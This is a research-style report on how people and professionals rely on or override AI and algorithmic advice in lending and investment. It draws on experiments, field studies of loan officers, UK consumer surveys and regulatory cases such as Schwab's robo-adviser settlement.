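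Participants without help had an average score of 0.757, and those who saw a statistical model's estimate averaged 0.802. The model itself averaged 0.823. Telling participants which factors had raised or lowered the model's estimate did not significantly improve their scores. The best group of participants averaged 0.813. They made their own estimates before seeing the model's and could then revise them.

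No group did better on average than the model, so most participants would have gained by copying it. But the experiment is a poor test of whether people can add something the model lacks, because participants saw only the seven facts that the model used, whereas a loan officer may also know that the applicant has just lost her job.

The usual argument for deciding first is that it makes people think for themselves before the AI can influence them. Green and Chen's results suggest that participants who decided first also learned from the model's estimates on earlier loans. Even their initial estimates averaged 0.799, far above the 0.757 of people who never saw the model, and they improved sharply after the first loan. About three-quarters of this group's advantage over unaided participants therefore existed before they saw the model's answer for the loan in question.

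However, they did not learn to judge their own performance. In the same group, participants who were more confident tended to score worse, and those who rated the model as more accurate tended to have seen it perform worse.

Better estimates don't always lead to better decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 lay participants took part in one of two simulations. One involved government home-improvement loans, where the lender has to weigh the risk of default against its aim of helping people on low incomes. The risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also made participants more reluctant to lend at every level of risk they perceived, which cut government aid by 8.3%. Calculating *d* and *f* can't detect this change in how much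 risk people would accept, because the calculation needs a correct answer for each case.

### Professionals who went their own way

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The HR professionals chose whom to hire for a task of adding up numbers. The bankers chose which person to lend to in each of 12 pairs.

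The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had already played a game in which each borrowed 100 units of play money, worth €4.30. An investment tripled this to 300 units, and the borrower decided how much to send back. The banker earned the amount that one of the chosen borrowers had returned.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems, along with the grade for each characteristic. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. Participants knew which type of system they were using.

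Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either system every time, but they earned no more than colleagues without AI.

The grades still influenced decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while those using the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can therefore produce a clear bias even when reviewers disregard most of the advice.

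The Commission's summaries could leave different impressions of how often the overseers followed AI advice. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accurately reports that they were as likely to follow advice from either system, but this could suggest that they followed it often.

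In the study, following the generic system also paid most participants better than their own choices, so someone who overrode it to avoid discrimination risked losing money. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the system.

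The lending task was rather artificial, and age and income may not predict how much of a windfall a stranger will send back. The systems' accuracy, 92% for the generic lending model and 85% for the fair one, may also be overstated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of borrowers.

### Too much trust and too little

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals they studied showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion usually means rejecting an algorithm's good output after seeing it make mistakes. People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. But the professionals complained that they had no feedback on the AI's performance, so they were probably not reacting to its mistakes. They seem to have trusted their own criteria more than the AI.

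In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, one group saw the model's estimate, gave their own, and then learned whether the borrower had defaulted. They scored only 0.779 and agreed with the model less often than any other group. After the first loan, they gave estimates of 0% nearly three times as often. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so even a well-calibrated estimate of 20% looks wrong to someone who judges it by one loan.

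This complicates the Policy Lab's recommendation to give decision-makers data on their performance. Results averaged over several hundred loans would probably do less harm than an alert after each loan, but neither experiment tested this.

Other people follow AI too readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a laboratory study of hiring in which participants' choices reflected the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations.

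A reviewer can show both automation bias (a low *d*) and algorithm aversion (a high *f*), so a cure for one need not worsen the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, participants who saw no explanation overrode only 40% of the wrong advice and failed to follow 30% of the correct advice.

The experiments suggest, but don't prove, that people tend to accept a wrong output when it comes with reasons and nothing in front of them contradicts it, and to reject a good one when they have strong preferences or believe they know something the system doesn't. The professionals in the Commission's study were most willing to use AI for analysing data and least willing to let it assess softer qualities, such as an applicant's performance in an interview. A loan officer who has met the borrower may therefore override the AI too often,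 while an adviser skimming a finished suitability letter may not override it often enough.

### Explanations that people can check

Newer experiments show mixed results for written explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI is usually right, following it more often still reduces total errors.

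*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that, judging by the published figures, was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
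| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers and caught more of its mistakes, so the improvement did not come only from agreeing with it more often.

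The difference may depend on whether a reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the reasoning against the text. But a fluent explanation of why Fund A suits a customer doesn't show that she has a credit card. The FCA's results fit this account, since 92% of people with the full list caught an error that the profile contradicted, while only 51% noticed that the algorithm had ignored income.

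Reviewers also did well in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the reviewers had to check whether each case met a set of requirements. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. A bank could set up its reviews similarly, with a separate question about whether the file records the customer's debts.

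Explanations of wrong AI suggestions mislead some people more often than others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled participants with no experience of AI 73.3% of the time and those with experience 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, at 59.0%. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so these gaps may reflect other differences between the groups.

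### Confidence displays, delays and deadlines

A bank could instead show how sure the system is. In the LSAT experiment, displaying the predicted probabilities helped people recover from more wrong answers but made them reject more correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced overreliance.

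Displaying a system's confidence can only help if that confidence tends to be lower when the system is wrong. The bank's app could correctly rate Fund A as the best of its three funds, with 95% confidence, without having any information about the customer's debts.

Asking people to think before they see the AI's answer has better support. The evidence includes Green and Chen's lending experiment and a study of nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists among earlier tests of remedies. Buçinca's study used steps such as making people decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Bank staff with a queue of cases may well dislike such steps too and find ways round them, for example by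 typing anything when asked for their own view and then accepting the AI's.

Deadlines make this more likely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles with AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from the rest. Logic puzzles are very different from loan files, but a simple calculation shows the risk to a bank. If a shorter deadline halved the detection rate of the reviewer in the first example, from 40% to 20%, and she still made 2% of the correct outputs wrong, there would be 59 errors, more than if she had not reviewed the outputs at all.

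### From volunteers to bank staff

Most of these participants were members of the public working for small payments. Green and Chen argued in 2021 that we can still learn something about professionals from such experiments. They cite research finding that financial professionals were more loss-averse than laypeople, and that greater experience did not protect them from priming, in which an earlier cue influences a later decision. They also note that laypeople in similar experiments had used risk scores much as real judges did. But they accept that specialist knowledge and professional identity affect how people respond. The studies they cite conflict on how well experts cope with a model's errors, and one found that experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did.

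*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with laypeople recruited through Prolific on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only a wrong label from the AI, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the laypeople 75.5%. When they also saw the AI's written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Training helped only a little, and the tutors may have lost some of their advantage when the AI gave reasons for its wrong answer.

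Some of these effects probably run in the same direction in banks. An adviser, like a customer, can't see what a fluent letter leaves out, and a stated rule may distract him from whether it is sensible. The percentages are almost certainly different. The FCA's participants met an error in three out of five cases, which gave them good reason to keep looking, while a bank reviewer may go all morning without meeting one. But she can telephone the customer, and she may remember a similar case that went wrong. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that some loan evaluators improved on an algorithm by overriding it selectively, although too much disagreement made their decisions worse.

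There is less evidence on financial text than on scores. Kapadia and colleagues say future research should test whether people appropriately accept, reject or escalate AI financial advice. A bank can already measure *d* and *f* among its own staff by adding test cases with known answers to their normal queue. Most of these cases should contain no errors. If every case contained an error, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

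## Field studies of bankers and loan officers working with AI

Unlike paid volunteers in an experiment, loan officers have targets to meet, may know the borrower, and may have to explain a loan that goes wrong. In several field studies, staff could change an AI system's output in their own work, and often did. Whether this helped depended mostly on which cases they changed and why.

### Bankers with the final say

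Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied both the bankers who produced investment advice and the customers who received it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and occupation, to predict default, and was correct for 73% of the loans held back for testing.

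In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches assessed ten loans each. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-point scale and recommended whether to invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The screen left out the AI's investment recommendation so that bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying a yes or no. They earned €10 for a correct answer on two randomly chosen recommendations, one initial and one final.

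After the bankers saw the rating, their agreement with the AI's investment recommendation rose from about 58% to 70%. Their final recommendations were on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. However, a sample of 27 bankers is too small to rule out a loss of seven or eight points. The bankers also saw only the seven facts that the AI had used, so they could not add private knowledge, which is one of the main reasons for giving a banker the final say.

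The researchers then chose ten loans to show to customers. The "joint" advice on each loan was whatever the bankers had most often recommended after seeing the AI's rating. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two loans. The AI favoured lending €5,000 to a care worker who earned €25,000 and opposed lending €30,000 to an engineer who earned €97,200. The bankers reversed both recommendations. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers were wrong about the care worker and right about the engineer. The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right on seven of the ten loans.

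### What customers did with the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the two branches. Yang and colleagues excluded seven who gave the same answer throughout. For each loan, customers chose whether to invest €100 or keep it, once before seeing any advice and once after. The researchers paid 20 customers the actual result of one randomly chosen decision.

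The researchers randomly assigned 45 of the remaining 130 customers to AI advice and 42 to joint advice. The other 43 received the joint advice with a description that mentioned only a banker. None of them discussed the loans with the banker, who appeared only in an on-screen description.

On four loans, the AI advice and the joint advice were identical. Customers' final decisions on these loans matched the advice 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% when a banker had been involved. The gap was 15.5 percentage points in the main estimate, which adjusts for differences such as age and first decisions. Customers who didn't know about the AI followed the advice about as often as those who did, so a belief that a banker and an AI do better together probably doesn't explain the gap.

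Yang and colleagues also report that joint advice led to payoffs 44.92% higher than AI advice, but this doesn't mean that customers made 45% more money. The figure comes from a model of ln(payoff + 1). On that scale, the difference between keeping the whole €100 and losing it is ln(101) − ln(1), or 4.62. The estimated effect was 0.371, and it came from the riskier loans. Avoiding a total loss in eight more decisions out of every hundred would have about the same effect (0.08 × 4.62 = 0.37) and would be worth roughly €8 per loan.

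Even this gain depended on the advice being correct, as it was on all four loans where the two groups received identical advice. Customers who followed it more closely were bound to do better on those loans. Across all three groups and all ten loans, the choices customers made before seeing any advice would have returned an average of €115 for each €100, and their choices afterwards €111. Both versions of the advice opposed a five-year loan at 18.25% interest, which the borrower repaid and would have turned €100 into €231. The advice did make returns less variable, which a cautious customer might consider worth the €4 drop in the average.

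### Comfort without better advice

Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2024 to find out why the banker mattered. It also fixed a weakness of the branch experiment, which had assured customers that the banker's commission gave no reason to mislead them. Online, all 87 participants in the analysis received the same recommendations and learned that their adviser was right about 70% of the time. Participants advised by a banker working with AI followed the advice 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those advised by AI alone. The adjusted gap was 7.1 percentage points.

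Before they knew who would advise them, these participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 70% and a banker's significantly lower. But the banker's involvement seems to have increased emotional trust (roughly, how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser), mainly among people who had been unsure of their own first decisions. Participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more often.

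The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the banker made a difference. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so some may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just followed the advice. Accounting for emotional trust also reduced the gap only from 7.1 points to 5.9. Emotional trust is probably part of the explanation, but other factors may matter as much.

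If a banker makes people more comfortable without making them expect better advice, the banker's name should make bad advice more persuasive too. Yang and colleagues warn of this but did not test it separately. Suppose an adviser signs the app's recommendation of the fund that charges 0.8% without looking for a cheaper one. A customer who might have doubted the app may now trust the recommendation because her bank's adviser signed it. A review that corrects nothing could therefore leave her worse off than no review.

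This is compatible with the fund experiment, in which chatbots were at least as persuasive as human advisers. In that experiment, people and chatbots wrote their own arguments, while the savings bank's customers saw much the same ratings and recommendations under different names.

### Letting lenders move the credit line

A lender can gain more from staff who have information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers receive goods and pay later. All of the suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit line.

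On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to move the recommended credit line up or down. The platform told them to use the slider to add their expertise and private information. The other half still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers could already ignore the recommendation to some extent, and their lending differed from it by an average of 62%. The slider led to an 18% larger increase in these deviations than in the control group, with no detectable change in total lending. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. They also shifted credit away from the safest customers towards those with lower scores.

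Even so, the proportion of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for the others. Suppliers with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. "Default" here means a payment up to 30 days late, much milder than a default on a bank loan.

The improvement came from private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues infer that people can still add something when a borrower is very hard to observe from outside. For example, one supplier noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

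Participants with the slider did worse on late payments and credit scores when many suppliers were competing for the customer. But their total orders grew much faster than the control group's, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. This would look like bad judgement if only late payments were counted, though the supplier might think the extra orders were worth the risk.

The results cover only the two months after the slider's release, and the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. The platform didn't save the slider adjustments, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Trade credit differs from bank lending because it usually carries no interest and a supplier learns about its customers from their orders.

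### Approving what the AI rejected

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made all of the company's lending decisions. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited how much the company could charge risky borrowers, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer now reads the AI's report, spends about half an hour talking to the applicant and the colleague who handled the application, and decides.

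The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. It suggests terms even for applications it recommends rejecting, so Chen and colleagues could compare its terms with the officers' on every approved loan.

| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
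| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers were more generous in every respect, which cost the company an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was almost zero, and the officers' decisions did better than the AI's terms on 52% of loans, but a small number of very poor decisions pulled the average down. After the researchers limited the most extreme values, the worst result was a loss of 27% relative to the AI's terms and the best was a gain of 11%.

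These figures don't show whether the officers were right to approve applicants the AI would have rejected. For those loans, the AI's estimated profit assumes that the company lent on the AI's terms, but following the AI would have meant refusing the loan. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted higher interest rates and repaid just as reliably. The sample leaves out everyone the officers turned down. The 60.9% figure is also not a good guide to how often officers elsewhere would overrule an AI, since this company hired its officers because the AI rejected too many people.

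In the study, loan officers added more profit when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a model, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a son's willingness to help pay the interest. Each kind of note was associated with an improvement of about 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent.

Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might be trying to meet a weekly target. Each of these was associated with a reduction of about 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent. Reductions were similar or larger for complicated applications, and smaller during busy hours and the half hour before dinner. These conditions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the pattern.

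In a randomised experiment at a car lender, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and a 6.8% lower default rate than human underwriting. People and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. The difference was also larger where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters had an incentive to charge too little in order to win the loan.

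Complex applications and obscure borrowers pose different problems, which may explain why people did worse on complex car loans but improved on the model for obscure trade customers. A complex application contains a lot of data, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu in which loan officers used fewer pieces of such data than a machine-learning model did. Data on an obscure borrower may be missing, but a reviewer might get it with a phone call. A bank that sends its most complicated files to human reviewers may therefore be choosing the wrong ones, unless the reviewers can obtain new information.

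### Disagreeing for a reason

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studied what leads loan evaluators to override an algorithm in the right cases. Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that the improvement came from the fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes.

The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Evaluators who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be right. They tended to override the algorithm when its factors seemed to contradict one another. For example, an evaluator might examine a rejection more closely if most of the listed factors suggested a reliable borrower. These evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that defaulted.

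Another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, supports showing explanations to staff. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. The combination also reduced gender bias. In Green and Chen's lending experiment, by contrast, explanations didn't significantly help volunteers who saw only the seven facts the model used. An explanation may be more useful to someone who has other information to check it against.

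### Targets, blame and experience

Before the slider experiment, Costello and colleagues asked suppliers how satisfied they were with the platform's credit scores. Only 14% replied, giving an average rating of 7.2 out of 10. One supplier called the scores excellent for well-established companies but said they fell short for certain others. This supplier had learned from experience where the model was weak, which is more useful than general trust or distrust because it shows which recommendations need checking.

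Staff also need to be able to disagree without getting into trouble. The suppliers' employers often required a Credit2B report before they would approve credit. Some lending staff had to follow its recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it with a senior manager's approval. Moving the slider changed the report, so the paperwork still matched the decision. The slider may have worked partly because it let lenders act on what they knew without having to defend a departure from the report.

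The platform made it easy to disagree with the AI but didn't save the adjustments, so a manager couldn't use its records to check which ones had been right. A bank could keep both the AI's figure and the employee's, and require a short reason for the change only when the difference is large.

A loan officer is also more likely to be blamed for a wrong approval than for a wrong rejection. If she approves someone against the AI's advice and the borrower defaults, the mistake can be traced to her. If she follows a wrong rejection, the borrower goes elsewhere and nobody finds out it was wrong. An officer judged only on defaults therefore has good reason to accept every rejection, while one judged only on the number of loans has good reason to overrule them.

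On 1 July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly evaluating officers on the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues found that after this change in incentives, private information added more to profits, and personal connections and Friday deadlines did less damage. The pressure of lagging behind colleagues did not ease. Fatigue and complicated applications did more damage than before, perhaps because officers were trying to think harder about each case. A bank that makes its staff responsible for loan quality may therefore also need to give them fewer cases.

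Chen and colleagues suggest that staff might also override an AI to show that they are still needed. Taking away the override doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because an employee who can't change the score may still be able to change the income figure that goes into it. A slide presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites 2013 work by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate the information in an application to get it approved.

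### From scores to written advice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns predictive models that produce a risk rating or a credit line. The Chinese lender's system uses language models to analyse some of its information, but the officers still decided on an amount, a rate and a term. On generative AI, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bertomeu and colleagues used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to examine financial analysts. By their account, analysts had made language models part of their work, and this affected their forecasts. This finding doesn't show how well professionals catch the tools' mistakes.

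The results for scores may not apply to written advice. Loan evaluators made good overrides when they noticed that an algorithm's factors contradicted one another. A fluent letter that omits a fact may contain no contradiction, so an adviser would have to check it against the customer's file to find the omission, which takes longer.

Overrides of text are also harder to count than overrides of numbers. If a loan officer raises a recommended credit line from £10,000 to £15,000, the bank can record the change and later see whether the borrower repaid. If an adviser rewrites two sentences of a suitability letter, the bank would have to read both versions to find out whether he corrected the advice or only made it more polite.

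Generative AI could also take over some of the work that gave loan officers their advantage. A chatbot can ask an applicant about a lawsuit or help from relatives and include the answers in its report. The bank would then benefit from information that older models missed, but the officer might contribute less, much as the slider added little for companies on which the model already had social media data. If the officer no longer talks to the applicant and only reviews the chatbot's summary, she may not know whether it misunderstood an answer or failed to ask a follow-up question.

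## What surveys and reported cases show about trust and harm

In most of the experiments, researchers chose who saw the AI's advice, so the results don't show how many savers would choose to ask for it. Surveys can show this, as well as what people think of the answers and what protection they expect. But survey figures for use vary widely. In one survey for the FCA, 16% of people used AI for help with their finances, while in another, three months later, about 80% had used it for help with investing.

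### Sixteen per cent or four in five

The higher figure comes from the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. On 24 July 2026 the regulator surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 through the platform Attest. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the next year. More respondents trusted AI tools (56%) than TV and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%).

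The lower figure comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which it commissioned from the research company Yonder for the Mills review. In April 2026 Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with a current or savings account, which 98% of UK adults have. It asked whether they currently used AI for tasks such as budgeting, managing savings or reviewing investments.

A sample of 666 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Much of the gap must come from who answered. The July survey left out people over 40 and people with no interest in investing. In Yonder's survey, around a third of people who had shopped for investments in the past year had used AI to help, about twice the overall figure. The questions also differed. Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain index funds has used AI for help with investing, but may not currently use it for any task.

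Differences between the populations surveyed don't explain every gap in the results. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports a survey of 1,000 adults by the research group STRAT7, in which 55% had used AI for financial guidance in the past year. "Guidance" is a broad word, and asking about a whole year includes people who used AI only once, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 16% and 55%. Yonder's figure deserves more weight because its sample was five times as large and the FCA has published its questions and quotas.

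Even Yonder's figure may be too high, because people who join an online survey panel probably use AI more than those who don't. Yonder set a quota for internet ability, which should reduce this bias. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), a survey of 4,073 American adults, addressed it differently, by using a panel that NORC at the University of Chicago recruited from randomly chosen households.

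### Trust to do what?

Yonder asked about trust in several ways, and the answers were very different.

| Trust in AI tools | All consumers | People who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| To explain things clearly | 57% | 75% |
| To give useful guidance | 53% | 71% |
| To admit when they don't know something | 20% | 27% |
| To provide accurate information (trust "completely" or "a lot") | 19% | 28% |
| To avoid giving misleading information | 16% | 23% |

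The same people gave all these answers, so one number can't measure how far the public trusts AI. The young investors' 56% is close to the share of all consumers who trust AI to give useful guidance. The young investors' figure might have been much lower if the FCA had asked them about misleading information.

A customer can, without contradiction, trust a chatbot to be useful but not trust it to avoid misleading them. But this kind of trust only works if the customer can tell which answers are wrong, and they have little chance of noticing a fund or a debt that an answer leaves out.

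Only 26% of consumers thought that tools like ChatGPT provided reliable financial information or advice, and 36% thought they did not. Among those who had used AI for their finances, 57% thought it reliable. These people may have come to trust AI through good experiences, or they may have started using it because they already trusted it.

Baxter's *Majority of investors believe ChatGPT could provide 'reliable' financial advice* reports an even higher figure. The communications agency AML Group and a research company surveyed 1,100 UK adults with at least £10,000 invested, and 77% believed that ChatGPT could provide reliable advice. Respondents could believe this while thinking that ChatGPT doesn't yet provide reliable advice.

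### Beliefs about protection

In the July survey, 44% of young investors wrongly believed that regulation covers financial information from AI, and 32% wrongly expected compensation through the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when an authorised firm fails. Most (73%) knew that AI can provide inaccurate information.

The FCA also found that 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, while 86% understood the need to check its sources. These figures add up to 124%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of the sample held both views. Some of them may have meant that AI is enough once you have checked its sources, and others may have agreed with two statements that each sounded reasonable. The 38% said that relying solely on AI was acceptable, not that they had done it or planned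 to.

Yonder asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose tool for advice about investment options. Forty percent correctly answered that neither of the two formal routes listed was available, 39% said they didn't know, and only 21% wrongly chose a formal route. Mills warns that people who don't know these routes are unavailable may rely on AI without protection.

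The FCA's results for people who already used AI for their finances are more worrying. They were no more likely to be right about their protection (39% were), but 41% chose at least one wrong answer and only 20% said they didn't know. They seem to be more confident but no better informed. Among regular AI users, 39% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them thought they would have a route to complain, compared with 18% of those who trusted it to do neither.

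These beliefs may come from experience with banks. Mills reports that many participants in eight focus groups, held in London and Leeds in March 2026, assumed that safeguards for AI were already in place. A saver who knows that a scheme protects her bank deposits could easily assume that a similar protection covers a chatbot's advice about those deposits.

### What users say they did next

Yonder also asked people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did afterwards. For investments, 78% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, 13% spoke to a person at a financial firm, 18% followed the AI's suggestion and 6% ignored it.

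The FCA's summary that less than a quarter of consumers follow AI advice is too reassuring. People could choose more than one answer, but at least 76% of those shopping for investments chose neither "followed" nor "ignored", and nobody knows what they bought. The customer with £20,000 might read that Fund A suits her, find matching details on the bank's website, and buy it. She could truthfully report that she had compared the advice with another source, but the check wouldn't have helped her find the cheaper fund if neither source mentioned it.

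The official account also describes current use as mainly assistive, meaning that people use AI to summarise, explain and compare. This is the most common use among people who use AI for personal finance tasks, at 72%, but 61% also ask it to suggest what they should do based on information they provide. If the reply names an investment, it is very close to a personal recommendation. About a quarter upload personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

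Answers about future products are even less reliable. After reading descriptions of possible services, 20% of consumers said they would definitely or probably use AI that managed some of their finances by itself within limits they had set. Yet only 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which most such services would need. The descriptions mentioned attractive goals such as lower fees and avoiding missed payments, but the question about access didn't. Mills's statement that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them therefore depends heavily on how Yonder worded the question.

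### Surveys of firms and their staff

Firms share some of the public's worries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, supported by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Among the firms, 70% named hallucinations and unreliable output as a leading risk, and 55% named the loss of human oversight. More traditional institutions (60%) than regulators (42%) were worried about losing oversight.

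Regulators, firms and AI suppliers disagreed about who should answer for a failure. Among regulators, 38% would place primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI suppliers agreed. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case, which would leave customers unsure whom to blame. Over half of the firms (55%) and 76% of large institutions found it difficult to measure the value of their AI systems, so they would probably find it difficult to measure the harm too.

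In October 2026, the two British authorities published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Legal 500 warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The firms were also describing their controls to their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to sound careful.

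According to Lewis Silkin, 94% of firms reported having firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but continuing monitoring and periodic reviews were much less common than checks before launch. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. If a supplier's update made a chatbot stop asking about debts, many banks might not notice.

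*London finance staff embrace AI but want human oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 500 employees at London financial firms, in which 88% used AI tools daily or weekly. Its publisher, Bloomberg, sells data and software to such firms. The sample ranged from front-office staff to senior managers, so the 88% isn't an estimate for advisers, and it doesn't show how much of the use affected customers. While 90% said AI had made them more productive, nearly three-quarters said it had not reduced their workload, which is a bad sign for any bank that expects AI to free up time for careful review.

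### Cases that left a record

None of these surveys measured losses. Proven losses from a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice are hard to find in public records, and the best-documented cases involve other automated systems.

In June 2022 the SEC announced that three subsidiaries of the American broker Charles Schwab would pay $187 million over its robo-adviser, an automated service that chooses and manages a portfolio for each customer. The service kept part of every portfolio in cash. Schwab told customers that it set the amount by a disciplined method, but the SEC found that, according to the company's own data, the cash would lower customers' returns for the same risk under most market conditions. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

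This is close to a dominated choice, although cash does better when markets fall. The system probably worked as its designers intended, without fabricating anything. Customers saw a portfolio that usually grew, so most had no reason to complain. The SEC was able to bring the case because it could examine the company's internal analysis.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not tested its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. No court decided whether the allegations were correct. Here too, rejected applicants could hardly have discovered any such effects, because each saw only their own result.

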